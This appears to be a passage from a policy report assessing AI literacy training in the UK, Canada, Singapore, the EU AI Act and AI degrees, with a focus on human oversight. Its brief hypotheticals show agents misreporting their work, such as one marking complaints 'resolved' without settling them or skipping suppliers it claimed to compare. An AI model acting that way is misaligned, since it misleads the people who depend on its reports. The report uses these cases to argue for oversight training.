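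The UK government advertises courses that take "as little as under 20 minutes". The Independent's *How to sign up for the UK government’s free AI courses scheme* (2026) counts 14 free foundation modules, lasting from 20 minutes to nine hours. The New Statesman (2026) puts their total length at 2,250 minutes, an average of about two hours and 40 minutes each.

Learners don't have to take all 14 courses to earn a virtual badge. They can complete one that covers all six skills in the *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026) from Skills England, the government's skills agency for England. If the 20-minute course carries the badge, it averages a little over three minutes per skill. The published rule requires completion and doesn't mention a test.

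Skills England nevertheless tells employers that the badge helps them know who can use simple AI tools "in a safe, effective and responsible way". Employers could easily miss the word "simple". In the same launch announcement, Zahra Bahrololoumi, who runs Salesforce in Britain and Ireland, praises the training effort for equipping workers with "the skills to manage autonomous AI agents today". The benchmark doesn't cover managing agents, which is much harder than using a simple tool.

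### The six benchmark skills

Skills England explains each of its six skills in a sentence or two. The author treated each skill as one unit and scored it on the scale used for the American framework.

| Skill | Score above 0 | Wording behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing clear instructions for AI tools | Specification 1 | "Writing clear instructions improves the quality and accuracy" |
| Using AI tools for routine processes and tasks | None | |
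| Using simple software that automates work tasks | None | |
| Adjusting how an AI tool works | Specification 1 | "choose things like tone of writing or privacy and safety settings" |
| Understanding risks and consequences | Human oversight 1 | "when to rely on AI or when to use their own judgement" |
| Analysing information using AI tools | None | |

Evaluation scores 0 throughout. The last skill includes checking outputs for accuracy and spotting errors, which is useful but counts as output checking rather than evaluation. Robustness also scores 0, because "AI is not always accurate" leaves out which conditions make it less accurate. A stricter coder might not give the point for settings, since choosing a tone of voice barely counts as specification.

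The highest scores match those of the US Labor Department's framework, published about two weeks later. Both governments seem to have pictured a person who types a request into a chatbot and reads the reply.

The third skill doesn't fit that picture. Skills England's example is software that sends reminders without the worker having to write code. Suppose a bookkeeper sets up such a tool to chase unpaid invoices while she is on holiday, and it sends courteous, accurate-sounding emails to customers who have already paid. Reading the emails won't reveal the fault unless she also compares the list of recipients with the bank account. This could be an ordinary error rather than misalignment, but she would find either one the same way. The benchmark covers starting the automation but not checking what it did.

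Even output checking gets little emphasis. In the blog post *AI Skills Boost*, Skills England's chair, Phil Smith (2026), summarises the benchmark in four points: risks, prompts and settings, dashboards, and automating routine tasks. He omits checking what the AI produced, even though he was describing his own agency's standard.

### What the benchmark dropped from the AI Skills Framework

Skills England built the benchmark from an earlier and fuller document, the AI Skills Framework. Nisreen Ameen, a researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, developed the framework with the agency and published it in October 2025. Skills England promised at the time, in *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*, to use her report to shape the materials for the industry training programme.

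The framework and the benchmark share three groups of skills, which Skills England's *Executive summary with introduction and next steps* (2025) defines. Technical skills are those needed to "operate, monitor, and guide AI systems effectively in real-world settings". Non-technical skills let people "critically evaluate AI tools for efficiency", among other things. Responsible or ethical skills include ensuring accountability, assessing bias and applying the law.

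The benchmark reduces the technical group to writing instructions and using tools for routine tasks. It keeps "operate" and arguably "guide", in the form of prompting, but drops "monitor". It also doesn't mention assessing bias, and it replaces "evaluate AI tools" with checking the tools' outputs.

The author scores the three definitions 1 for human oversight, because of "monitor", and 1 for evaluation, because of "critically evaluate AI tools". They score 0 for robustness and for specification, although a generous coder could count "guide" as specification. The point for evaluation is also generous, because an agent that closed 400 complaints in an hour without settling any would rate very highly on efficiency.

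The framework and the benchmark both get a 1 for human oversight, so the scores don't show part of the loss. The benchmark gets its 1 for a decision about whether to rely on AI. Monitoring, which means watching a system that is already running, is much closer to what someone supervising an agent does.

Skills England's summary applies the three types of skill at every level, including entry level, so the framework did not reserve monitoring for managers. One reasonable defence of the cut is that the benchmark is for beginners and a 20-minute course can't cover the whole framework. But even a short course could include one exercise on monitoring, since the bookkeeper needs to learn only to check the bank account as well as the emails.

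The workshops behind the framework also suggest that employers want more than prompting skills. Skills England lists "Interpreting AI outputs" as a skills gap in five of the ten sectors it reviewed, including health, finance and defence. The agency warns that the workshops were not statistically representative, so the count indicates only that the concern is common. The CBI, an employers' organisation that has since joined AI Skills Boost as a partner, says in its *AI Skills Report* that AI is driving demand for "hybrid skills like oversight and judgement".

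Ameen published *What Works for AI Upskilling in the UK* in June 2026, after 23 workshops with around 150 organisations, ten case studies and an employer survey with 536 responses. She advises against treating AI skills as "a one-off course or a simple tool demonstration", but the programme awards its badge for one course. She wants staff to learn when not to use AI, and training in regulated sectors to be tied more closely to safety, oversight and accountability. These recommendations are closer to the framework, which she developed, than to the benchmark. Her evidence comes largely from what organisations report about training, and it doesn't show whether the people they trained catch more faults.

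### What the company courses teach

Companies write the courses that lead to the badge. Smith names Accenture, Google, IBM and Microsoft among the developers. In a guide for consumers, Wade (2026), in *Free AI classes now open to every UK adult*, lists a course from each:

- Google's "Introduction to Generative AI"
- Accenture's "Digital Skills: Artificial Intelligence"
- IBM's "Getting started with AI"
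- "Learn AI for Business Success", from Microsoft and Founderz

Wade describes their content as the evolution of AI, prompt writing and the use of AI tools in real workflows. The Independent also highlights mastering prompts and using AI for business innovation.

Other company courses that the British state recommends have a similar emphasis. Government Digital and Data's *Artificial intelligence fundamentals*, a public list of learning material, includes Google AI Essentials for beginners, along with courses on Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle products. Learner reviews on Coursera's *Google AI Essentials* page cover four parts of the course: "Introduction to AI", "Maximize Productivity With AI Tools", "Discover the Art of Prompting" and "Use AI Responsibly". A reviewer for Class Central, a directory of online courses, counts five modules, only one of them focused on prompting, and describes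 the course as an easy introduction in which people learn to draft emails, agendas, presentations and spreadsheets quickly.

Titles and summaries like these contain too little detail to score. The US Labor Department's framework also has an area called "Use AI Responsibly", which is mostly about how people behave. Google's module could be similar, or it could contain an excellent lesson on agents. The word "test" can also mislead. One course on Google's *Introduction to Generative AI* page offers to teach people to "develop, test, deploy, and manage applications", but learners use Google's AI model to test software and don't test the model itself.

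In the summaries, the companies choose to advertise speed and better prompts. The summaries don't show how much of the lessons covers faults in AI.

A course for the general public can go further. Elements of AI, which the University of Helsinki and the Finnish technology company Reaktor opened in 2018, has text and exercises that anyone can read online. Its chapter on machine learning explains that developers should test a system on examples they kept out of its training, because a system can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones. This is a basic principle of evaluation, and readers can follow it without knowing how to program. The course predates ChatGPT and teaches how AI works rather than how to supervise an agent in an office, but it shows that a mass audience can learn about evaluation. However, it takes many hours, and a 20-minute course would have room for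 only one such idea.

### Whether vendors are training their own customers

Critics of the British programme care less about misaligned AI than about who wrote the lessons. In February 2026 ten academics and campaigners published *The UK government's AI skills programme betrays UK workers* in Computer Weekly. They point out that the AI Skills Hub, the government's website for the scheme, listed 595 courses, of which Skills England had benchmarked only 14, or about 2%. They say all 14 came from big American organisations "promoting and training on their platforms".

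Five of the ten made the case at greater length in *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'* (Carmi, Duarte and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the courses train people "to be better workers and better consumers". They would rather the courses taught people their rights, how to negotiate over AI at work, and how to decide whether to use it at all.

The critics overstate one fact. The New Statesman found that one of the 14 courses came from a British firm, though it made up only 30 of the 2,250 minutes. The critics also have interests of their own. Duarte founded a non-profit that works on AI literacy, and the group wants public money to go to local organisations that already teach it. Neither point much weakens their main complaint that companies selling AI tools are deciding what the public learns about those tools.

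Reporting for the education newspaper FE Week supports part of it. Patel (2026), in *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*, found that around 60% of the listed courses required payment, and that many entries sent users to a provider's own platform. Sue Pember of HOLEX, an adult education network, feared that the hub could become "a marketing tool for selling high-cost courses". Microsoft, Google and Amazon, however, charged for only four of their 137 courses. They have less need to charge for courses that bring in customers for their software.

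In December 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade announced a scheme that explicitly links free training to product offers, several of them from AI Skills Boost partners (*Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses*, 2026). Intuit offers 75% off its accounting software for a year and a free module called "More with AI". BT offers half-price use of its AI Receptionist, which answers customers' calls around the clock.

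The receptionist is a good example of what the benchmark misses. A florist who takes up the offer will have an AI system talking to her customers while she sleeps. If it promises deliveries she can't make, or tells callers their orders are confirmed without recording them, she will have no draft to proofread and will have to compare the calls with the order book.

Smith defends the programme by saying that Skills England worked quickly with technology companies to make sure the chosen courses had "the quality and capability businesses need right now". In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) adds that the partners deliver the courses at no cost to the government. In an earlier answer he promised that the training would include responsible and ethical use. These are fair points, but none of them addresses the conflict of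 interest, because a free, well-made course can still teach little about how the sponsor's product goes wrong.

That conflict probably doesn't explain much of why the subjects are missing. The US Labor Department says it developed its own course, which also leaves out agents. Skills England, a public body, consulted industry experts but wrote its own benchmark. Governments evidently leave out these subjects even when vendors don't write the material. Technology companies also know more about these failures than almost anyone. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote the account of specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation described earlier, and Google could turn it into a ten-minute lesson for beginners.

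Vendors' conflict of interest would matter more if a government asked for lessons on noticing and correcting misaligned AI. A vendor has good reason to teach people to check facts, because a customer who repeats an invented statistic to her boss may stop using the tool. It has less reason to show its own agent falsely claiming to have done something, or to teach customers when they would be better off without an agent. A buyer of training could test vendors' willingness by asking each to include a recorded failure of its own product.

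Courses must cover Skills England's six skills to carry the badge. Skills England could therefore bring the subject into every badged course by adding a seventh skill, such as checking what an automated tool has done.

The hub's courses would also need better checking. Lovelace's *UK government is embroiled in controversy over flagship AI training hub* reports that the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex found a course on the hub that misdescribed British intellectual property law. The course's makers complained that the hub had used their material without permission. DSIT withdrew the course for review and said it took accuracy seriously. The accounting firm PwC runs the hub under a contract worth about £4 million. The mistaken course was apparently not one of the 14, but the case shows that a listing on a government site is weak evidence that anyone has checked the lessons.

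### What Britain counts

By January 2026 the industry partners had reported 1,001,147 completed courses. By April the total was 1.7 million, according to Enterprise Nation (2026), a small-business network that joined the programme in June. These figures count completed courses, and one person may have completed several.

The figures are even less informative about the badge. DSIT's total covers every AI course the partners delivered from June 2025, from basic literacy to machine-learning engineering, and includes training for the partners' own staff. Skills England didn't publish its benchmark until 28 January 2026, so the first million completions predate it. DSIT won't break the total down by company or course because of "commercial sensitivity".

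Most of those learners didn't come through the public website. According to a written answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the hub had 65,965 registered learners on 24 April 2026. That was about 10,000 more than five weeks earlier, but far fewer than the 1.7 million courses.

According to Patel, people in adult education are wary of such totals because of the online "skills toolkit" that the Department for Education ran during the pandemic. In its published figures, the department counted some web hits as registrations and some courses as complete after a user had looked at a resource for three minutes.

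The government plans to measure more than take-up this time. In a written answer about the hub, Baroness Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists surveys of skills and employability, cost savings, time saved and greater use of AI within organisations, but not the number of faults that workers catch. Measuring time saved could even count against careful workers, because a clerk who opens the refund ledger before accepting "All complaints resolved" takes longer than one who doesn't. Surveys of improved skills have a different weakness, because people who miss a fault don't know they missed it.

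### Canada's National AI Literacy Initiative

Canada gave the job of writing its courses to a research institute, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), and launched the National AI Literacy Initiative with it on 9 September 2026. The government expects the initiative to reach up to one million college and university students and more than 50,000 schoolteachers (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Government of Canada launches National AI Literacy Initiative*, 2026).

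Students get a free three-hour course, which colleges and universities can offer once they join a consortium. Teachers get six chapters with classroom materials. The institute planned to release the first chapter on 21 September and the rest during the autumn. A third version, for the general public, was due to start later in the year through community organisations, and their feedback would shape it before it opened to everyone. Trying a course on learners and then revising it is sensible, and neither the British nor the American government has described doing this.

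The department describes the teaching as a progression from understanding AI to using it and, for those who choose, building with it. Learners should be able to assess AI-generated information, recognise bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and decide how to use AI. Most of this again concerns AI output and how people use AI. The announcement also promises "the judgment to question it where it does not" serve people. This could include questioning a misbehaving agent, or it could mean only healthy doubt about a chatbot's answer.

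The student course has no scores below because an announcement isn't enough to judge it by. A government press release would rarely mention reward gaming even if the course covered it. The course will be worth scoring as a comparison with Britain, because at three hours it is a little longer than the average British foundation course, and the institute that wrote it doesn't depend on selling office software. If its lessons also stop at checking answers, vendor authorship will look like an even weaker explanation for the gap.

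### Singapore's courses and free subscriptions

Singapore's scheme puts more weight on practice. On 16 September 2026, its new Skills and Workforce Development Agency released a catalogue of more than 200 AI courses from about 30 training providers. Tan (2026) reports in *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses* that eligible citizens aged 18 or over who attend a course also receive six months of a premium AI tool, chosen from products including ChatGPT Plus, Google AI Pro, Microsoft 365 Personal and Manus AI.

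The Singapore Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Complimentary Subscription to Premium AI Tools* (2026) gives hands-on practice as the government's reason for the subscriptions. This is a reasonable argument, because six months with a tool gives a learner far more chances to see it fail than any of the British or American courses can. Manus, one of the tools offered, is an agent, so some citizens will practise on the kind of system that most beginners' courses leave out.

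But practice teaches people to catch faults only if they find out which results were wrong. Someone who asks an agent to compare 50 suppliers and accepts a neat table may never learn that it looked at only 12. After six months they will be faster and more confident, and possibly less inclined to check. A course could use the same subscription to give everyone a task with a known answer and ask them to find what the agent skipped.

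Singapore also has unusually good material for such a lesson. A training provider could build a morning's teaching around the approval triggers in the country's official framework for agents. Whether any of the 30 providers has done so depends on their syllabuses, which could vary widely across more than 200 courses.

The subscriptions raise the same commercial question as Britain's discounts, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft gain users who have spent six months getting used to their products. Fadli Fawzi, an opposition MP, asked the manpower minister how the government would judge whether the subscriptions had worked, and whether its survey of training outcomes would cover the short courses that qualify people for them.

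For individuals, the agency has commissioned an "AI Ready Quiz" from the Singapore Institute of Technology. It has 12 questions, takes about 15 minutes and places people at one of three levels of readiness. Because it is a self-assessment, it may measure how capable people feel rather than what they can do. Jasmin Lau, the acting manpower minister, told reporters she hoped all Singaporeans would become "a lot more confident in using AI". British ministers also worry about confidence. That is a natural goal for a government that wants people to start using AI, but people who supervise AI also need to know when not to trust it.

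### The programmes compared

The table gives each document's highest score, in the author's judgment. "Not scored" means that the public descriptions aren't enough to judge the course, which may teach all four subjects or none. The table lists no length for frameworks because others turn them into lessons.

| Programme | Length | Author | Specification | Evaluation | Robustness | Human oversight |
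|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI literacy framework | None set | Department of Labor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| US text-message course | About 70 minutes | Department of Labor, delivered by Arist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| British benchmark | None set | Skills England, with industry experts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| British AI Skills Framework (its three definitions) | None set | Nisreen Ameen, with Skills England | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
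| Britain's 14 foundation courses | 20 minutes to 9 hours each | Technology companies, nearly all American | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| Canada's course for students | 3 hours | Amii | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
| Singapore's 200-plus courses | Varies | About 30 training providers | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |

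## What European law requires staff and overseers to know

The American, British, Canadian and Singaporean schemes are voluntary for employers. Only the European Union (EU) gives organisations a binding, economy-wide duty to address AI literacy, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank Interface. The duty comes from the EU's AI Act, which covers both the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers).

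Article 4 of the Act covers the AI literacy of everyone who works with an AI system, including someone who uses a chatbot to write adverts. Articles 14 and 26 cover the people who oversee "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. The rules for overseers are much more demanding, but they don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

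### Article 4 before and after the 2026 amendment

The Act defines AI literacy as "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow people to make "an informed deployment of AI systems" and to become aware of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. This definition is more about deciding to use AI than about supervising it afterwards. A recital to the original Act adds that literacy can include suitable ways to interpret a system's output (European Union, 2024), but recitals explain a law and don't create duties.

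From 2 February 2025, providers and deployers had to do what they could to give their staff, and others using AI on their behalf, "a sufficient level of AI literacy", as Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) quotes the original text. The Act did not define "sufficient", and the qualifier "to their best extent" gave companies a defence. But the wording still referred to a result, so a company whose recruiters understood nothing about their screening software after a course would have had to explain why.

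On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reports that the package would have replaced companies' mandatory duty with encouragement from the Commission and national governments. The European Parliament resisted this change, and the final law left the duty with companies. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council of member states followed on 29 June, and the amendment took effect on 27 July.

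Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They must still consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom they will use it on. But the regulation adds that they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), an article from a German learning platform, welcomes the result as a pragmatic adjustment, since Article 4 could have disappeared.

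The recital justifying the change says that strict obligations would not suit every kind of company and would burden smaller ones in particular. It gives no evidence on whether training under the old rule had improved anyone's use of AI, and there may have been none to give. Interface found no published evidence that any literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires. The lack of evidence is less of a legal problem under the new wording, because a company that runs a course has taken a measure whether or not the course works.

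The new wording probably weakens the requirement less in practice than it appears to, since an undefined standard was always going to be hard to enforce. The measures must still suit the people and the system. An employer whose recruiters use software that ranks applicants would struggle to show that it had considered either if it gave them a 20-minute lesson on chatbot prompts.

### What counts as adequate training

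The Commission has been reluctant to specify what a course should contain. In the 2025 version of its questions and answers, the European Commission's *AI Literacy* sets out a minimum in four steps:

- Give staff a general understanding of AI, including how it works, which systems the organisation uses and what their opportunities and dangers are.
- Consider whether the organisation develops AI or only uses it.
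- Consider what employees need to know about the risks of the particular system, and whether they need to know how to reduce them.
- Build the training on those answers, allowing for what people already know and for the setting in which they will use the system.

Companies don't have to test what their employees know or give them certificates. An internal record of the training is enough. But the Commission warns that asking staff to read a system's instructions may be "ineffective and insufficient" in many cases. People with a degree in AI development normally count as AI-literate, though employers should still ask whether they know the risks of the employer's own systems.

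The minimum can be low. In one answer, the Commission says that employees who use ChatGPT to write adverts or translate text should learn about "the specific risks, for example hallucination". The American text-message course teaches the same lesson, which is to check the AI's output. If the employees later gave an agent access to the company's advertising account, they would also need to check what it had bought. Under the Commission's four steps, the company would have to recognise this itself.

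The Commission updated its answers when the amendment took effect. *AI literacy*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, already uses the new legal text and gives similar advice. It suggests starting with the basics of AI and its general risks, then covering the technology and risks of the organisation's own systems, and finishing with training for particular roles. None of this is binding, but the regulator recommends keeping good records because, it says, a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

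National authorities gained the power to enforce Article 4 in August 2026. The Commission had told companies that a penalty would be more likely if there was proof that poor training had led to an incident. An employer whose staff never notice a fault in an AI system may therefore never have to defend its training course.

The Commission gives companies examples in a public repository of more than 40 AI literacy practices, including formal courses, workshops, awareness events and schemes in which colleagues teach each other (European Commission, 2025). It collected them through two surveys, one sent to companies that had signed its voluntary AI Pact and the other open to any organisation.

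The repository is useful for ideas, but inclusion is weak evidence of quality. The European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* explains that officials check entries only against minimum criteria of transparency and reliability, and that publication implies neither endorsement nor evaluation. A company that copies an entry isn't presumed to have complied with the law. Some entries in an earlier compilation, the EU AI Office's *Living repository of AI literacy practices*, were only plans.

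The amendment could improve on this. It requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply with Article 4, and requires the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, to recommend common objectives for AI literacy. Those objectives would be an obvious place to mention checking what an agent has done. The recital suggests drawing on two frameworks, one for citizens' digital skills and one for primary and secondary schools, but neither is specifically about supervising AI at work.

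### What overseers of high-risk systems must be able to do

The rules on human oversight divide the work between the company that supplies a high-risk system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must supply it in a way that enables the overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table summarises the current legal text from the European Commission's *Article 14*. The last column is the author's interpretation.

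| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" | Human oversight and robustness |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output | Human oversight |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | None (output checking) |
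| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Human oversight |
| (e) | Intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar | Human oversight |

This is much closer to behaviour checking than anything in Article 4. An overseer has to watch a system while it runs and be able to stop it, whereas a talk about risks could satisfy Article 4. Cabral (2025), in a legal analysis written before the amendment, draws the same distinction, saying that the overseer needs specialised knowledge of the particular system, while other staff need a more general understanding of the systems their organisation uses.

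The difference also appears on the coding scale, although the scores describe what the texts call for and not what anyone teaches.

| Text | Specification | Evaluation | Robustness | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 and the definition of AI literacy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The Commission's four steps (2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The German regulator's suggested content | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
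| Article 14's five points | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The 2 for human oversight is higher than any score for the American and British documents. The score is based on the whole list, which breaks oversight into specific abilities, such as being able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", and explains what automation bias is. A stricter coder could give a 1, because the list doesn't cover when an overseer should step in.

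Evaluation scores 0 because monitoring a live system isn't the same as testing it systematically. A generous coder could give it a 1, since nobody can understand a system's limitations unless someone has tested it, but the overseer may rely on the provider's tests and never learn to run one. Specification also scores 0 because overseers must watch for unexpected behaviour, and a system with a badly chosen target may behave exactly as its designers expected.

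The wording on automation bias is also modest. The overseer has to "remain aware" of the tendency, but a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming a psychological bias in a statute. This report later covers the experimental question of whether warnings or training reduce the bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This nearly matches this report's definition of human oversight, but it doesn't mention time. A regulator might reasonably read "support" as including time, but an employer could also claim to have provided support by setting up a helpline.

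Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. They must keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months. This partly answers the objection that workers have no evidence with which to check an AI system's behaviour, but Article 26 doesn't require the overseer to be able to read the logs.

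### An employer that screens job applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 2,000 applications for 50 jobs. It uses an AI system it has bought to rank the applicants, and its recruiters read only the top 200. The system learned from the chain's past hiring, when managers rarely interviewed anyone with a gap in their employment, so it ranks nearly every parent returning to work below 200th. The chain wanted the best shop staff, but the system ranks applicants by how closely they resemble people the chain hired before.

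The recruiters see 200 perfectly good applications. Checking each one more carefully won't help, because the fault is in the 1,800 they don't read.

Under Article 4, the chain must take some steps to develop its recruiters' AI literacy, taking into account that they will use the system on job applicants. A short course on how the ranking works, what the scores mean, and the risks of bias and loss of privacy would probably be enough. A recruiter who took it might wonder whether the ranking was biased, but the chain wouldn't have to teach her how to find out or give her permission to do anything about it.

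Articles 14 and 26 would require more of both companies. The supplier would have to enable the recruiters to understand where the ranking is weak, monitor it, override it and stop it. The chain would have to choose recruiters who are competent to do this, train them and give them the authority. In practice, a recruiter would need to be able to:

- find out which kinds of applicants the supplier tested the system on, and which it didn't
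- read a random sample of low-ranked applications each week and compare them with the shortlist
- interview someone in 900th place without asking for special permission
- pause the system before it sends out rejections.

This list is the author's view of what the legal wording would mean for this job. Neither article contains it, and a company could argue for less. The random sample matters most, because it is the only task that would reveal that parents are missing. A recruiter who only watched for anomalies could easily overlook this, since the system has ranked people the same way from its first day.

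The chain would also have to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them. Some rejected parents might then question the result, giving the chain another chance to discover the fault.

Employers may not take the training requirement very seriously. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Even if the chart shows who has authority, it is no evidence that this person would recognise a bad ranking. For overseers of high-risk systems, Interface recommends a documented assessment of competence, repeated at least once a year or whenever the system changes. The chain could cheaply test its recruiters by giving them a ranking with strong applicants deliberately moved to the bottom.

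The IAPP article contrasts systems that rank applicants with a chatbot that answers employees' general questions. If the supermarket used only the chatbot, Article 4 would apply but the rules for high-risk oversight would not. The same is probably true of the complaints agent described earlier. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose and the setting in which an organisation uses it, not on how many steps it takes unsupervised. For many of the clerks and bookkeepers who work with agents, training will therefore be required only under Article 4, the weaker duty.

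### When the rules for overseers begin

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to systems like the supermarket's from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Union says it postponed the dates because technical standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities.

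Some employers will have longer, because the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. The exemption extends to copies of the same design sold after that date. A supplier could therefore put a ranking tool on the market in November 2027 and still be selling the same design in 2029, and its customers would not have to appoint trained overseers. Suppliers that update their software often may lose the exemption quickly, depending on which updates count as significant. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

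The delay gives the Commission time to explain what "necessary competence" means. The amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, and the Commission had already said that its guidelines on high-risk systems would touch on literacy when discussing human oversight. Until the delayed rules apply, an employer that screens applicants with AI has to support its recruiters' AI literacy, but the Act doesn't require it to ensure that someone is able to stop the system.

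## What AI and computer science degrees require

In its guidance on the AI Act, the European Commission normally counts people with a degree in AI development as AI-literate. They have certainly studied how AI works, but they may not have studied how it goes wrong when nobody intends harm, because that depends on what their university made compulsory. This affects other people too, since some graduates will write the reward functions, run the tests and design the stop buttons that clerks and recruiters later depend on.

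### The American survey of majors and minors

For *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026), Muzny, Ithier and colleagues searched for AI majors and minors at 569 American institutions that together produced 86% of the country's computer science graduates in 2023. A major is the main subject of an American bachelor's degree, and a minor is a smaller second subject. By April 2026 they had found 73 majors, up from 62 at the end of January, and 89 minors. They analysed the 66 majors and 87 minors whose full requirements were public.

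Their software used two search services to find likely web pages and DeepSeek, a language model from a Chinese company, to pick out the right ones. About a third of the links the software first produced were wrong, so people checked them by hand and looked for the missing pages. DeepSeek then extracted each programme's type and required courses from its pages. The researchers confirmed every programme's type by hand. They don't mention checking the course lists or how they sorted courses into categories, and the results depend on both. With 66 majors, each mistake changes a share by 1.5 percentage points.

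Ninety-two percent of the majors require a general AI course, and 77% require machine learning, in which a system learns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Only 37.9% require a course in ethical or responsible AI. Among the minors, 78.2% require general AI and 24.1% require ethical or responsible AI. Minors are short, and 59 of the 87 have just one compulsory course, which leaves little room for others. The ethics figures probably miss some teaching because they exclude general courses on computing and society.

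Muzny and colleagues sorted the courses into 13 categories. Four cover general AI and machine learning at different levels and in combination. The others are language processing, computer vision, deep learning, reinforcement learning, robotics, data science, responsible or ethical AI, final projects, and miscellaneous AI. There is no category for safety, evaluation or robustness.

The subjects may still be taught. The categories describe whole courses, so three weeks on testing within a machine-learning course would not appear. A compulsory course on AI safety would probably be classed as ethics or miscellaneous AI, and at least 14 majors require a miscellaneous AI course. The categories suggest at most that courses on these subjects were too rare among the requirements to need their own label.

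A course labelled general AI can also include a good lesson on misalignment that the label doesn't reveal. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes an introductory course that any auditor would class as general AI. In the first week of the spring 2026 course, students played Universal Paperclips, a browser game in which the player is an AI making paperclips at the expense of everything else. They then wrote a short paper connecting the game to ideas including specification gaming and the limits of human-in-the-loop oversight. On the author's reading, the assignment scores 3 for specification because students hand in work on it. A stricter coder would give it a 2 unless students also had to repair a bad instruction.

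### Five degrees in four countries

The author scored the published requirements of five AI degrees. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes each course in a paragraph in its *Bachelor of Science in Artificial Intelligence (Business)*. The scores for the other four degrees are based on course titles or a programme summary. UTM, in Malaysia, lists its courses by year in *Curriculum Structure* (2024) and marks them as compulsory in *Bachelor of Artificial Intelligence with Honours* (2024). The third degree is the German engineering programme that Schleiss and colleagues audited. The last two are Case Western Reserve University's *Artificial Intelligence, BS*, in Ohio, and Portland State University's *Artificial Intelligence BS*, in Oregon.

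A title can name a subject but can't explain it, so it never scores above 1, and a 0 means only that the wording doesn't mention the subject. The scores are therefore minimums. (The British company courses went unscored for a similar lack of detail, but a list of compulsory courses does at least show which subjects have a course to themselves.)

| Degree | Text scored | Specification | Evaluation | Robustness | Human oversight | Wording behind the score |
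|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, AI (Business) | Descriptions of the six core AI courses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | "model evaluation" |
| Malaysia, AI | Titles of compulsory courses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Germany, AI Engineering | Titles of required modules | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | "Explainable and Secure AI" |
| Ohio, AI | Programme summary | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | "evaluate them with respect to both performance and their broader societal impact" |
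| Oregon, AI | Titles of required courses in the last two years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

The evaluation scores are almost certainly too low, because the Emirati, Malaysian, German and Oregon degrees all require machine learning, which is hard to teach without having students test a system on data it hasn't seen. A full syllabus would probably score a 3.

Whether these degrees teach specification is harder to guess. The Malaysian degree has a compulsory course in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. That course is the natural place to show that an agent can collect its reward without doing the job, but a lecturer could cover this in twenty minutes or skip it. No technical course is as natural a place to teach human oversight. Students who learn about it at all will probably do so in an ethics course, which the Malaysian degree schedules in the first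 year and the Oregon degree in the last.

MBZUAI students choose one of four ethics courses, which cover moral philosophy, law and ethics in business, AI's effects on society, and data privacy and security. A student who chooses the last can meet the ethics requirement by learning about encryption and European privacy law. None of the four course descriptions mentions supervising an AI system or testing how it behaves. This is an odd gap in a degree that is meant to prepare students to lead AI projects and that gives 36 of its 120 credits to industry placements.

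### What CS2023 recommends

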